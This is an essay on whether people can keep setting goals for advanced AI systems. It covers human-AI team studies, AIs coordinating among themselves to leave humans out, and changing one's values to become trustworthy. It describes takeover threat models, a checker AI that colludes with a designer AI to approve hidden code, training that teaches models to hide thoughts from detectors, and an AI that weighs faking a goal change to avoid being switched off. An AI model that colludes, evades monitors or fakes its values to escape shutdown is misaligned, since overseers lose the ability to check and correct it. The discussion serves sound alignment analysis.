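### Doing the thinking and setting the goals

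Ana could likewise do two different jobs in the hybrid. She could do some of the thinking, by proposing plans and catching mistakes, or she could set the goals that the thinking serves.

The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* describes a version of the first job, in which people do the tasks that algorithms do badly, such as making decisions that depend heavily on context. This job lasts only until algorithms can do those tasks well. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, describes the second, in which machines would do most of the processing and the brains connected to them would supply the values and goals.

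The slow-component objection is much weaker against the second job. If Ana describes once what she wants for the river instead of ruling on every dam, she adds almost no delay and still has a say. The AI's superior intelligence also doesn't make its goals better than hers by her own standards. A brilliant engineer can tell her which dam would produce the most power, but that wouldn't settle whether power matters more to her than fish.

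Musk has often suggested that a layer of AI could serve the cortex as the cortex already serves older parts of the brain. Those older parts produce hunger, fear and desire. They do little of our complex thinking, but the cortex spends much of its time working out how to satisfy them.

The precedent is less reassuring than it sounds, because the clever part can also change the simple part. People whose appetite gets in the way of their plans now take drugs that suppress it. If Ana's goals got in the way of the AI's, it might similarly find ways to change them. The AI half of a hybrid could also run well on its own, whereas the cortex can't leave the body and compete without it.

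### The rise and fall of human-plus-engine chess

For years, people who thought that humans would keep a share of the thinking used chess as their favourite example. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where each man could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

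In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were very good at judging which program to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Many writers on the future of work took this as a model for other jobs.

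The amateurs' method depended on the programs making mistakes that a person could recognise. Engines then improved until they made very few such mistakes. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading engine Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. Correspondence players are still allowed to consult engines for days before each move, but their top-level games now nearly always end in draws. A person who overrules a modern engine will most likely play a worse move.

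People still decide what chess is for. They want to watch humans play, so the official world championship bans engines, and chess has remained popular. But the organisers can do this only because no rival can take the championship away by playing better chess. An investment fund that banned AI to preserve a role for humans would lose its clients to rivals that used it.

### What experiments on mixed teams have found

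The chess pattern turns up in many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The paper compared these results using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

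The human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than the humans working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. When the human was better, the team scored 0.46 higher than the human alone, but when the AI was better, the team scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

Two tasks from one set of experiments show how this happens. In the first, people classified pictures of birds. They got 81% right on their own, the AI got 73%, and together they got 90%. In the second, they looked for fake hotel reviews. The AI again got 73% right, people alone got 55%, and the team got 69%. Because each review was either genuine or fake, people who overruled the AI either corrected a mistake or introduced one. The team scored four points below the AI, so for every hundred reviews, people introduced about four more mistakes than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse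 at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

As the AI improves, it becomes harder for a person to improve on its answers. Suppose an AI is right 99 times out of 100. A person who catches every mistake, but also wrongly overrules 2% of the correct answers, fixes one answer per hundred and ruins about two. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision. When the AI performed better than the human, an operator who cared only about the score would have done better to take that decision away from the human.

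Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text and makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those the teams scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. Leaving out the most unusual experiments shrank the loss to 0.20.

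Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task than when both worked on the whole task. The analysis doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, since the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways. The finding still fits the bird and hotel results, because a person with a separate subtask has fewer chances to overrule a correct AI.

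Vaccaro and colleagues divided their own work in a similar way. They chose the question, the rules for including papers and the main statistical tests in advance. AI agents then searched about 15,500 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The researchers did little of the work themselves, but if they had asked a different question, the agents would have produced a different paper.

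All these experiments measured performance on a goal the researchers had chosen, so they can only test the first job. Evidence that doctors make an AI worse at finding tumours, for example, doesn't show that patients should have no say in whether to operate.

### Proofs and code in 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The same month, three computer scientists published a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they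 wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

These mathematicians and computer scientists lost much of the first job and kept the second. Claude ended up far ahead of Alpöge, but it was still working on the problem Alpöge had set. Keeping the second job is unusually easy in mathematics, because the goal can be stated in a line or two and a computer can check every step of the proof. Ana can't state so exactly what she means by a wild river, and no program can certify that she has got one.

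People seem to take part much more often in writing software. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers review this code, and that AI's share was 25% in October 2024. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Google DeepMind said about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab also said that AI had not significantly sped up its progress.

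That may already be changing. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) found that discoveries in mathematics had sped up, but saw no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Outsiders can't easily check either account. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

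Even if the 88% figure is right, it is weak evidence of how much people decided. One engineer might have redesigned a change, while another typed a sentence of instructions and approved whatever came back. Approval can be required and still have little effect. Britain's monarch has to approve every act of Parliament, but no monarch has refused since 1708, so replacing the monarch with someone else would change almost no laws. Alpöge took part less and less as the proof went on, but had set the goal of all the later work by choosing the problem.

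### Keeping the goals without doing the work

The best reply to the slow-component objection is that people have never had to be the most capable to set the goals. Shareholders hire managers who know far more about the business than they do. Democracies let citizens who couldn't design a tax system vote out a government full of economists. Voters have this power because they have to live with the results, so a more capable AI wouldn't automatically have a better claim to it. Ana might keep the job of setting goals because a law guarantees it or because engineers built the system to pursue her goals.

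Neither arrangement has to slow the system down much, but pursuing her goals may reduce its growth. Suppose her system grows by 8% a year because it leaves her river alone, while a rival that starts at the same size and dams every river grows by 10%. After 40 years, her system has just under a third of their combined resources instead of half. After a century, it has about 14%. No law has taken anything from her, and she still sets the system's goals, but the system matters less and less.

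Ana could reply that her system should copy its rival, grow as fast as possible and use what it gains for her goals later. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. It works well for goals that can be postponed. But protecting Ana's river can't be postponed if the fish in it will be extinct by then, and people need food, clean air and a tolerable climate the whole time. A rival without humans to look after doesn't have to use resources on any of this.

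A lasting arrangement would therefore have to stop rivals from gaining much by dropping their humans. This could happen if human goals took few resources to satisfy, which is plausible if AI makes the world so rich that keeping a few rivers wild uses almost none of its wealth. Otherwise, the major competitors would all have to accept the same limits, and someone would have to catch any that cheated.

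The system would also have to keep pursuing Ana's goals when it built its successors, and she would need some way to tell if it had stopped. She doesn't have to follow its reasoning, any more than a passenger has to understand an engine to notice that the train is going to the wrong city. But she does have to see the results she cares about early enough to act on them. People are already struggling to keep up with this kind of checking. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week but also that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of AI output to verify. Ana could have an independent AI do the checking, but then she would have to trust that AI.

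The comparison with owners and voters is weakest on enforcement. Shareholders can rely on courts and police to remove a manager who ignores them, and governments that ignore their voters have faced strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire. These checks work because the people in charge need other people's labour and cooperation. If AIs do the work, run the courts and guard the buildings, Ana has nothing important to withhold. Like the pensioners' property in Hanson's future, her right to set the goals would then last only if the AIs had some reason to enforce it, whether from their design or from an agreement among themselves.

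## Could people win a place in agreements among AIs by changing their values?

An agreement could give the AIs such a reason. If they wanted something that only Ana could provide, they might agree to give her goals some weight in return, and then keep the agreement. But several writers on AI risk expect AIs to make their important agreements only with one another, because AIs will be able to establish trust in ways that humans can't. If so, Ana might get a place only by making herself as easy to trust as an AI, which is the purpose of the treatment in her offer.

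### How AIs could leave humans out

Two parties often miss a deal that would benefit both, because neither can be sure the other will keep to it. People get around this with courts, contracts and reputations. AIs could have better methods, according to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement. One AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it is honest. If that proved too hard, AIs might redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy. Or two AIs could supervise the construction of a third that both trusted to represent them, much as Dai suggested in 2008.

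Ana couldn't take part in any of this. If an AI invited her to help supervise a joint successor, she wouldn't know enough to propose a design or to tell which of the AI's designs would cheat her. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of dangers on the website of the research institute MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligences with different goals. He thinks the superintelligences would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

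The same list argues against using one AI to check another, which was Ana's best hope of noticing that her system had stopped pursuing her goals. Suppose people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and a second to check the design. The designer's secret goal is to make staples, and the checker's is to make paperclips. The designer could hide code in its blueprint that would create a new superintelligence to split the universe between the two of them. Only the checker would be clever enough to spot the code, and its promised share would give it a strong reason to approve the blueprint.

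Ana could send an obedient AI to negotiate for her. But in the 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai doubts that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could merge with one that doesn't. A human who could rewrite the merged AI could undo the deal at any time, so other AIs might exclude Ana's representative for the same reason they exclude Ana.

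This shows only that AIs could do without humans. They would leave humans out only if they also had little to gain by including them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is likely, because two AIs dividing things up between themselves don't need to declare that most of the Earth belongs to people who couldn't put up much of a fight.

### Would the law protect people anyway?

Hanson's pensioners don't need a place in the agreement, because they rely on the law that the robots use among themselves. Hanson thinks the robots' values would mostly affect humans in minor ways, much as immigrants might bother you by crowding your favourite hiking trails. But AIs that merged wouldn't need that law, so Dai concludes in a 2019 post that trying to protect humans by preserving today's legal institutions would probably be futile.

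Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the law would help much even if the AIs stayed separate. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer would steal a neighbour's car. An AI could likewise rob humans without worrying other AIs. Humans have treated other humans this way too. In the 1880s European governments negotiated with one another over who could claim which parts of Africa, and their respect for one another's claims didn't protect the Africans who lived there.

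*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a blog post whose author was partly persuaded by Hanson's view, begins with a calculation that a powerful AI might make. At first glance, the AI would take people's property whenever its value to the AI, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of what people would produce with it. Suppose Ana's land is worth 100 to the AI, stealing it would cost 10, and she would grow crops on it worth 5. The AI gains 90 by stealing the land and 5 by leaving her alone. The law protects her only if it raises the cost of stealing above 95. It could do so if the AIs' own property depended on the same land registry, and cancelling Ana's title made all the other titles less secure.

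People could most plausibly win a place in agreements among AIs early on, while AIs still use institutions that people built. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an arrangement to break down. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which the mice make by running across a board with options written on it. They don't claim to know when the humans would take over, only that the mice wouldn't stay in charge. The mice would do better if the humans had to protect the mice's property to keep their own, but it is hard to think of a reason why they would have to.

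### Can AIs read one another?

The case for exclusion assumes a lot about what AIs can do. In Dai's example of merging, AIs combine their utility functions, but critics point out that today's AI systems don't have a utility function written down anywhere. Whatever goals a neural network has are spread over billions of numbers, so asking two networks to trust each other after exchanging code would be like asking two people to trust each other after exchanging brain scans. Yudkowsky agrees that networks are hard to read, and complains in *AGI Ruin* that nobody knows what goes on inside them. His argument therefore needs future AIs to be much better at reading networks than people were when he wrote it.

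Dai replies that the AIs don't have to write their goals down as a formula. Each could isolate the part of its network that rates outcomes, and they could build a system that maximises a weighted average of the two ratings. Dai concedes that they would probably have to look inside those parts to agree on the weights. If some AIs' goals were too tangled up with everything else to isolate, Dai would expect AIs with separable goals to outcompete them, because those AIs could benefit from merging. Nobody has shown that an AI can have separable goals and still be nearly as capable, as this argument assumes.

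AIs could also fake their code, by showing one program and running another. In the discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a post about cooperation between AIs, one participant answers this with a procedure that doesn't require either AI to prove anything about itself:

1. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer their resources to it.
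4. They both shut down.

A sceptic objects that each AI could cheat by not shutting down, and that nearly every business deal involves some cheating, always of a new kind. Transferring resources gradually limits the damage. If the AIs hand over their resources in a hundred equal instalments, one that stops gains about a hundredth of the total before the other notices. A person could also hand over resources in instalments, but could not usefully monitor the construction.

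Another objection is that AIs will gradually get better at coordinating. If they take over most decisions while they are only somewhat better at coordinating than people, they will still have many uses for courts and contracts. People would also see power becoming more concentrated and could try to stop it. AIs might find some agreements harder to enforce than humans do, since a program that can copy itself to another continent is hard to punish.

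These objections make it doubtful that AIs could soon exclude people by any of these methods. They are much weaker evidence that AIs never could, because they give no reason to think AIs will stop getting better at excluding people. Ana's best chance of joining an agreement is therefore probably before AIs become very good at making agreements without her.

### Why it can pay to change what you want

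An agent might get more of what it wants by changing what it wants. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AIs will nearly always protect their utility functions, but he described a few exceptions. In the most interesting one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an AI makes itself value revenge, even when taking revenge would set back its other goals, and then shows others that it has done so. They would be less likely to attack it, so it might never have to take revenge.

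Miller and colleagues extend this idea to promises. In one of their examples, a woman called Alice can be nice or mean to an AI, which promises her a reward for being nice. But she has to choose first, and once she has been nice, the AI has nothing to gain by giving her the reward. They give no numbers, so the ones here are only an illustration. If Alice is nice, she loses 1 and the AI gains 10. If the AI then gives her the reward, it loses 4 and she gains 3.

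| What happens | Alice gets | AI gets, by its old goals | AI gets, by its new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice is nice and the AI pays | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Alice is nice and the AI doesn't pay | −1 | 10 | 5 |

With its old goals, the AI would rather keep the reward, because 10 is more than 6. Alice can work this out, so she is mean and both get nothing. Now suppose the AI changes its utility function so that breaking a promise costs it 5. Keeping the reward is then worth only 5, so the AI will pay. If Alice can see the change, she is nice and the AI ends up with 6, which is better than 0 by both its old goals and its new ones.

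Alice doesn't have to be certain that the change is real. If she thinks it is real with probability p, she expects 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, from being nice, which is positive whenever p is above one third. The penalty also has to be large enough. The AI saves 4 by cheating, so it would still cheat if the penalty were 3.

The AI has reason to adopt the new goals rather than just behave as if it had them, because Alice responds to its goals as well as its behaviour. She acts before it does, and if she sees the old goals, she expects it to cheat.

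According to Miller and colleagues, an AI should change its utility function only if it expects to do better as judged by its current one. This will usually require that the AI cares how others treat it and that they can see at least part of its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would therefore probably leave its goals alone, while one with a few strong rivals would make some changes.

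### What economists and programmers have found

Economists reached a similar conclusion about observable preferences by studying evolution. In the approach that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, people's preferences determine what they do, what they do determines how well they fare, and the preferences of those who fare best become more common. Suppose someone proposes how to split $100 with you, and you both get nothing if you reject the proposal. If everyone knows that you only care about money, you can expect an offer of about $1. If everyone knows that you will angrily reject anything under $40, you can expect $40. The angry preference makes you richer if people can see it. If they can't, they make you the same offer as everyone else, and you lose money when you angrily reject it.

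In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how much this depends on whether players can see each other's preferences. When they could, an outcome could last only if it was efficient, meaning roughly that the players couldn't do better between them. When they couldn't, the outcome was the one ordinary self-interest would have produced. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) added players who could deceive others about what they wanted. Under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome survived only if a player would gain less by departing from it than they would effectively give up to deceive others. In the promise game the AI saves 4 by not paying, so by a loose analogy Alice should worry if the AI could fake its new goals by giving up less than 4.

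Computer scientists have studied a more direct kind of openness. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes games in which each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Normally both defect. But each could submit a program that cooperates if the two programs' text is identical and defects otherwise. A player who submits anything else then gets at most 1 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to switch.

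Ana could never pass that test, because she isn't a copy of the AI. Even most programs would fail it, since a single extra space breaks the match. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such arrangements very brittle and study programs that run each other instead of comparing text. A program of this kind responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike. An AI that could simulate Ana might deal with her on this basis, but she couldn't simulate the AI.

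Reading code has worked less well in practice than the theory suggests. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models now do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that read the opposing program and adapted to it. But these short game programs are far easier to read than the models' own networks.

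Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome, however lopsided, in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. So openness might get Ana into an agreement, but it wouldn't guarantee her a good share.

Ana might also be able to let the AI read a legal document instead of her mind. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) lists company bylaws and constitutions, alongside software and model weights, as devices that parties could use to make commitments others can read. Ana could put her money in a trust whose charter says that it will stop funding lawsuits as long as the river stays wild. She wouldn't have to change her values, but this would work only if the trust had something the AI wanted and courts would enforce the charter against her.

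### What could Ana prove?

Miller and colleagues write about AIs that modify themselves, which leaves open whether people could do the same. Suppose the system could show Ana its construction plans early enough for her to object, and she promises not to leak them to the lawyers who are fighting the dam. Once she has seen the plans, leaking them would help the river, so the system expects her to break her promise and doesn't show them to her. A treatment that made her hate breaking a confidence could solve the problem without changing her love of the river. But the new aversion would have to be stronger than her temptation to leak, so the treatment would have to be more drastic if she loved the river more.

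The treatment also has to be worth it by her present values. On her earlier scale, the river as it is scores 60 and the dammed river 0. Suppose the chance of a dam is 50% if she can't see the plans and 30% if she can. Seeing them raises her expected score from 30 to 42. But the treatment might go wrong and leave her indifferent to the river, and she would then stop defending it. If the system would then be certain to build the dam, the treatment is worth having only if the chance of it going wrong in this way is below about 29%.

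She clearly cares how the system treats her, so the difficult condition is being observable. She could offer her behaviour as evidence of her values. Miller and colleagues expect an AI watched by others of similar intelligence to keep revealing what it cares about, and a person watched by a far more intelligent AI would presumably reveal more. However, years of good behaviour are weak evidence of what she would do in the one case where cheating would benefit her enormously.

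Brain recordings might add some evidence, but today's implants mostly decode attempted movement and speech, and none can verify that someone values keeping secrets. If the clinic adjusted Ana's treatment until a detector of untrustworthy thoughts stopped going off, her brain might only have learned to hide those thoughts. *AGI Ruin* warns of the same effect when engineers train AIs against such a detector.

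The most convincing proof that Ana's values had changed might come from observing the procedure. The system could watch the clinicians treat her, much as two AIs could build a successor in a place they both monitor. It could also compare her with thousands of people who had the treatment before. It would then know how often the treatment worked, even if it couldn't read the result in her brain. No treatment available today changes a chosen value precisely enough to build up such a record.

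Ana also has to prove that her new values will last. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI could change its goals to win trust and hide a virus that later restored the old ones. Others would suspect this and trust the change less. Ana could revert more simply, by stopping the pills. If a tenth of the treated people who still had their new values reverted each year, about 35% of the original group would still have them after ten years and about 31% after eleven. By then someone in Alice's position, who needed to be at least one-third sure, would no longer cooperate. A permanent change would earn more trust, but Ana couldn't undo it if the system cheated her.

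Even if Ana could prove perfectly to the system that her values had changed, she would be making a binding promise in exchange for one she couldn't verify. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that humans can't check AIs' promises, and changing Ana's values doesn't help her do so, though it makes her easier for the system to read.

Ana would also need something of value to the system. In the promise game, Alice can win a reward because her being nice is worth 10 to the AI. If the AI gained less from this than it gave up by rewarding her, it wouldn't offer a reward, however trustworthy she was. Ana might offer local knowledge, a signature that courts still require, or a promise not to obstruct construction. All of these are likely to lose value as the system becomes more capable.

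### What it costs to be readable

Once people can prove they are honest, those who don't will look as if they are hiding something. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that would force you to tell the truth on a first date or at a trial. Once everyone knew the spell existed, refusing to cast it would make you look worse than if it had never been invented. Ana might refuse the treatment because she was afraid of brain surgery, but the system could take her refusal as a sign that she meant to leak the plans.

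Her good reputation would also be weaker evidence that she would keep her promises. People often keep promises because they would lose others' trust by breaking them. If a treatment can restore that trust, they have less to lose by cheating.

Honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if it isn't sure. Suppose the AI loses 2 from a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. If everyone knows the AI can lie, the attacker won't believe anything it says and will always raid, so the AI loses 2. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will say the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle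 is weak. The AI then loses 10 half the time, or 5 on average. With these numbers the AI is better off as a known liar, but it would be better off honest if it lost 6 from a raid.

Ana would have a similar problem when she bargained. If the system could see that she would settle for ten kilometres of wild river, it would have no reason to offer her a hundred. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could avoid this problem by changing its goals so that it prefers no deal to a bad one. If two AIs have to agree on how to split $100, one that would refuse anything less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both have changed their goals in this way, they can't agree, and both get nothing.

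Readable people would also be easier to blackmail, because anyone who can see what they love most knows what to threaten. An AI could protect itself by making itself hate giving in to threats and letting everyone know it. Miller and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what counts as giving in. A barista, for example, also refuses to hand over a coffee until you pay for it. A person who could never yield to a threat might also be unable to accept a hard but reasonable bargain.

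### How a series of good deals can go wrong

An agent might approve every change to its goals and still end up working against what it first wanted. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, they both change their goals to give each product half the weight, and both expect to get more of what they originally wanted. Then a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

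Suppose the war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. If both AIs weight paperclips and thumbtacks at one half each, the war scores 40 and giving in scores 100, so both give in. The first AI, which originally wanted only paperclips, now prefers an outcome with none.

The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose she accepts a treatment that makes her care about cheap electricity as much as she cares about the river, in return for a promise to spare the river. Years later, someone offers her enormous amounts of electricity if she helps dam every river in the region, including hers, and learns to like the result. With her changed values, she may think this is a good deal.

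As a safeguard, Miller and colleagues suggest that when the paperclip AI first changes its goals, it should also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be worse by its original goals. But the thumbtack AI might object, because it would want to be sure that the other's new fondness for thumbtacks was permanent, and would trust it less if the old goals could easily take over again. Ana's change may likewise be worth less to others the more she protects what she originally wanted.

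Competition can push people further than any of them would choose to go. Miller and colleagues describe a classroom example in which a starving city asks Lord Voldemort for help. He destroys the remaining food, then offers to free the 70% of inhabitants who mutilate themselves the most from ever needing to eat again. Each person who wants to live has to mutilate themselves slightly more than others do, until survival is barely worth it. Miller and colleagues think AIs could sacrifice their goals in the same way. If each AI needs allies to survive, and AIs choose whichever ally cares most about its allies, every AI has to care less and less about anything else.

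People competing for a limited number of partnerships with AIs could face the same pressure. If Ana's neighbour lets the clinic change half of his values, Ana may have to let it change 60% of hers to get the place. Both would do better with a binding limit on how much anyone could offer to change, but each could gain by secretly exceeding it.

### Who should do the changing?

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose that humans change their values for a different reason. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, they argue that making AIs adopt human values won't be enough, and that human values will also have to change to keep up with AIs that keep developing and with the society the two would share. They would supervise AIs from outside and also try to give them a sense of self and empathy, so that the AIs wanted to treat people well. Researchers would also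 make AIs' values easier to interpret, partly so that people could understand them and adjust their own.

Humans would keep the final decision, so this isn't a plan for junior partnership. It also has little in common with Ana's treatment. Zeng and colleagues describe a gradual change across society, like people adapting to a new neighbour, and don't present it as a way to gain bargaining power. But they want AIs to follow human values while those values also respond to AIs, which creates a problem. If an AI helped change what people want, their later approval of it would be weaker evidence that it had treated them well.

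Some people have tried to influence AIs without offering to change themselves. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* is an open letter that tries to persuade a future AI that wiping out humanity would be against its own interests, for example because it might be in a simulation that someone is using to test how it behaves. Such an argument might keep people alive, but an AI could accept it completely and still keep them only as pets, giving their goals no weight in its decisions.

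Miller and colleagues offer a partly similar hope. An AI that takes over the Earth may expect to meet equally powerful AIs from elsewhere in the universe, and may treat life on Earth well to show them what it cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the farmer and the hen suggests that the other AIs might not care how it treated life on Earth.

In the story that opens Miller and colleagues' paper, humans end up in a better position than any of these. An AI with roughly human abilities wants only paperclips, and its programmers are thinking about switching it off. To reassure them, the AI changes its own goals, at first giving half the weight to what the programmers want. Later it gives equal weight to paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. By the time it is powerful enough to do as it likes, it no longer wants to turn people into paperclips, and it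 searches itself for hidden code that might restore its old goals.

The humans in this story don't have to change, because they make their deal while the AI still needs their permission to exist. Zeng and colleagues similarly observe that humans still have a chance to shape superintelligent machines, whereas gorillas never had a way to shape human behaviour. But the AI in the story considers pretending to change, and decides against it because the programmers would probably notice. Humans would have to be at least as good as those programmers at spotting a fake change, and they probably won't be by the time Ana gets her offer.

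## How would a merger of values divide the outcome?

Suppose Ana does get a place in an agreement, and she and the system trust each other enough to merge their goals. They could follow Dai's 2008 proposal and hand everything they own to a successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Suppose Ana has bargained her weight up from 5% to 6%. Depending on what she and the system want, that weight could get her everything she asked for or nothing at all, so it isn't the same as a 6% share of the future.

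### Why add the utilities up?

The usual argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His theorem requires that Ana, the system and the merged agent all rank gambles by expected utility, and that they agree on the probabilities. It also requires the merged agent to respect unanimity. If one gamble is at least as good as another for both Ana and the system, the merged agent must rate it at least as highly, and if it is also better for one of them, the merged agent must prefer it. The merged agent's utility then has to take the form

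U = w × (Ana's utility) + v × (the system's utility)

where w and v are positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025) explains the result with very little mathematics, and its reasoning also applies to Ana. Suppose she wants a wild river, the system wants a data centre, and they can toss one of two coins. With the first, heads gives both of them what they want and tails gives them nothing. With the second, heads gives Ana her river and tails gives the system its data centre. Each of them has a 50% chance of success with either coin, so both are indifferent between the coins, and the merged agent must be indifferent too. If it scores the outcome where both get nothing as 0, then half its score for "both" must equal half its score for "river only" plus half its score for "data centre only". The score for "both" is therefore the sum of the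 other two.

This leaves out fairness. Some people would choose the first coin because it always treats the two parties alike, but a merged agent of Harsanyi's kind has to be indifferent between the coins.

Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the merged agent violates unanimity only slightly, its utility function is still close to a weighted sum. Ana may not be able to rank every pair of options, but Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended the theorem to such people in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*.

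If Ana and the system each adopted the combined goal instead of building a successor, they would need to use the same weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows this for a broad class of cases. Suppose a kilometre of wild river is worth three units of electricity under Ana's new goal but only one under the system's. Ana will restore a kilometre even if it costs three units, and the system will stop once a kilometre costs more than one. If Ana restored one kilometre less and the system one more, they would have the same length of river and two more units of electricity.

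### What a weight of 6% buys

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Ana's weight is 0.06, the system's is 0.94, and the successor has one unit of resources to divide. Ana gets a share h and the system gets the rest.

If both utilities are linear, so that twice the resources are worth twice as much, the successor maximises

0.06 × h + 0.94 × (1 − h) = 0.94 − 0.88 × h

Giving Ana any resources would lower this total, so the successor gives her none, even though it counts her wishes in every decision.

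Now suppose both utilities are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of a party's share is worth the same to that party. Going from 1% to 2% then matters as much to Ana as going from 50% to everything. The successor maximises

0.06 × ln h + 0.94 × ln(1 − h)

It keeps moving resources to Ana until moving a little more would add as much to her term as it would take from the system's. That happens when 0.06/h = 0.94/(1 − h), where h is Ana's share, so she gets exactly 6%.

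The same method works for other combinations:

| Ana's utility | The system's utility | Ana's share at a weight of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0% |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0% |
| Square root | Square root | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 6% |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 6.4% |

The shape of Ana's utility function matters most here. If it is logarithmic, the first small amount of resources she gets is worth so much to her that even a small weight on her utility secures it. But a logarithmic function also makes ending up with nothing infinitely bad, which may be roughly right for food and water but is hard to believe for a share of the asteroid belt.

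These results also depend on the scales of the utilities, which are arbitrary. Suppose Ana multiplied all her utilities by 20. With linear utilities, the successor would value a unit of resources at 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 in Ana's hands and 0.94 in the system's, so it would give her everything. With logarithmic utilities, she would get 1.2/(1.2 + 0.94), or 56%. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that you can even build the weights into the scales instead of stating them separately. A contract that gives Ana a 6% weight therefore guarantees her nothing definite unless it also fixes the scales.

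### Choosing the scales

One option is to rescale each party's utility so that the party's worst outcome scores zero and its best scores one. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* defends this rule, partly because it does best on average over certain random sequences of future bargains. But linear utilities for one unit of resources already run from zero to one, so Ana would still get nothing.

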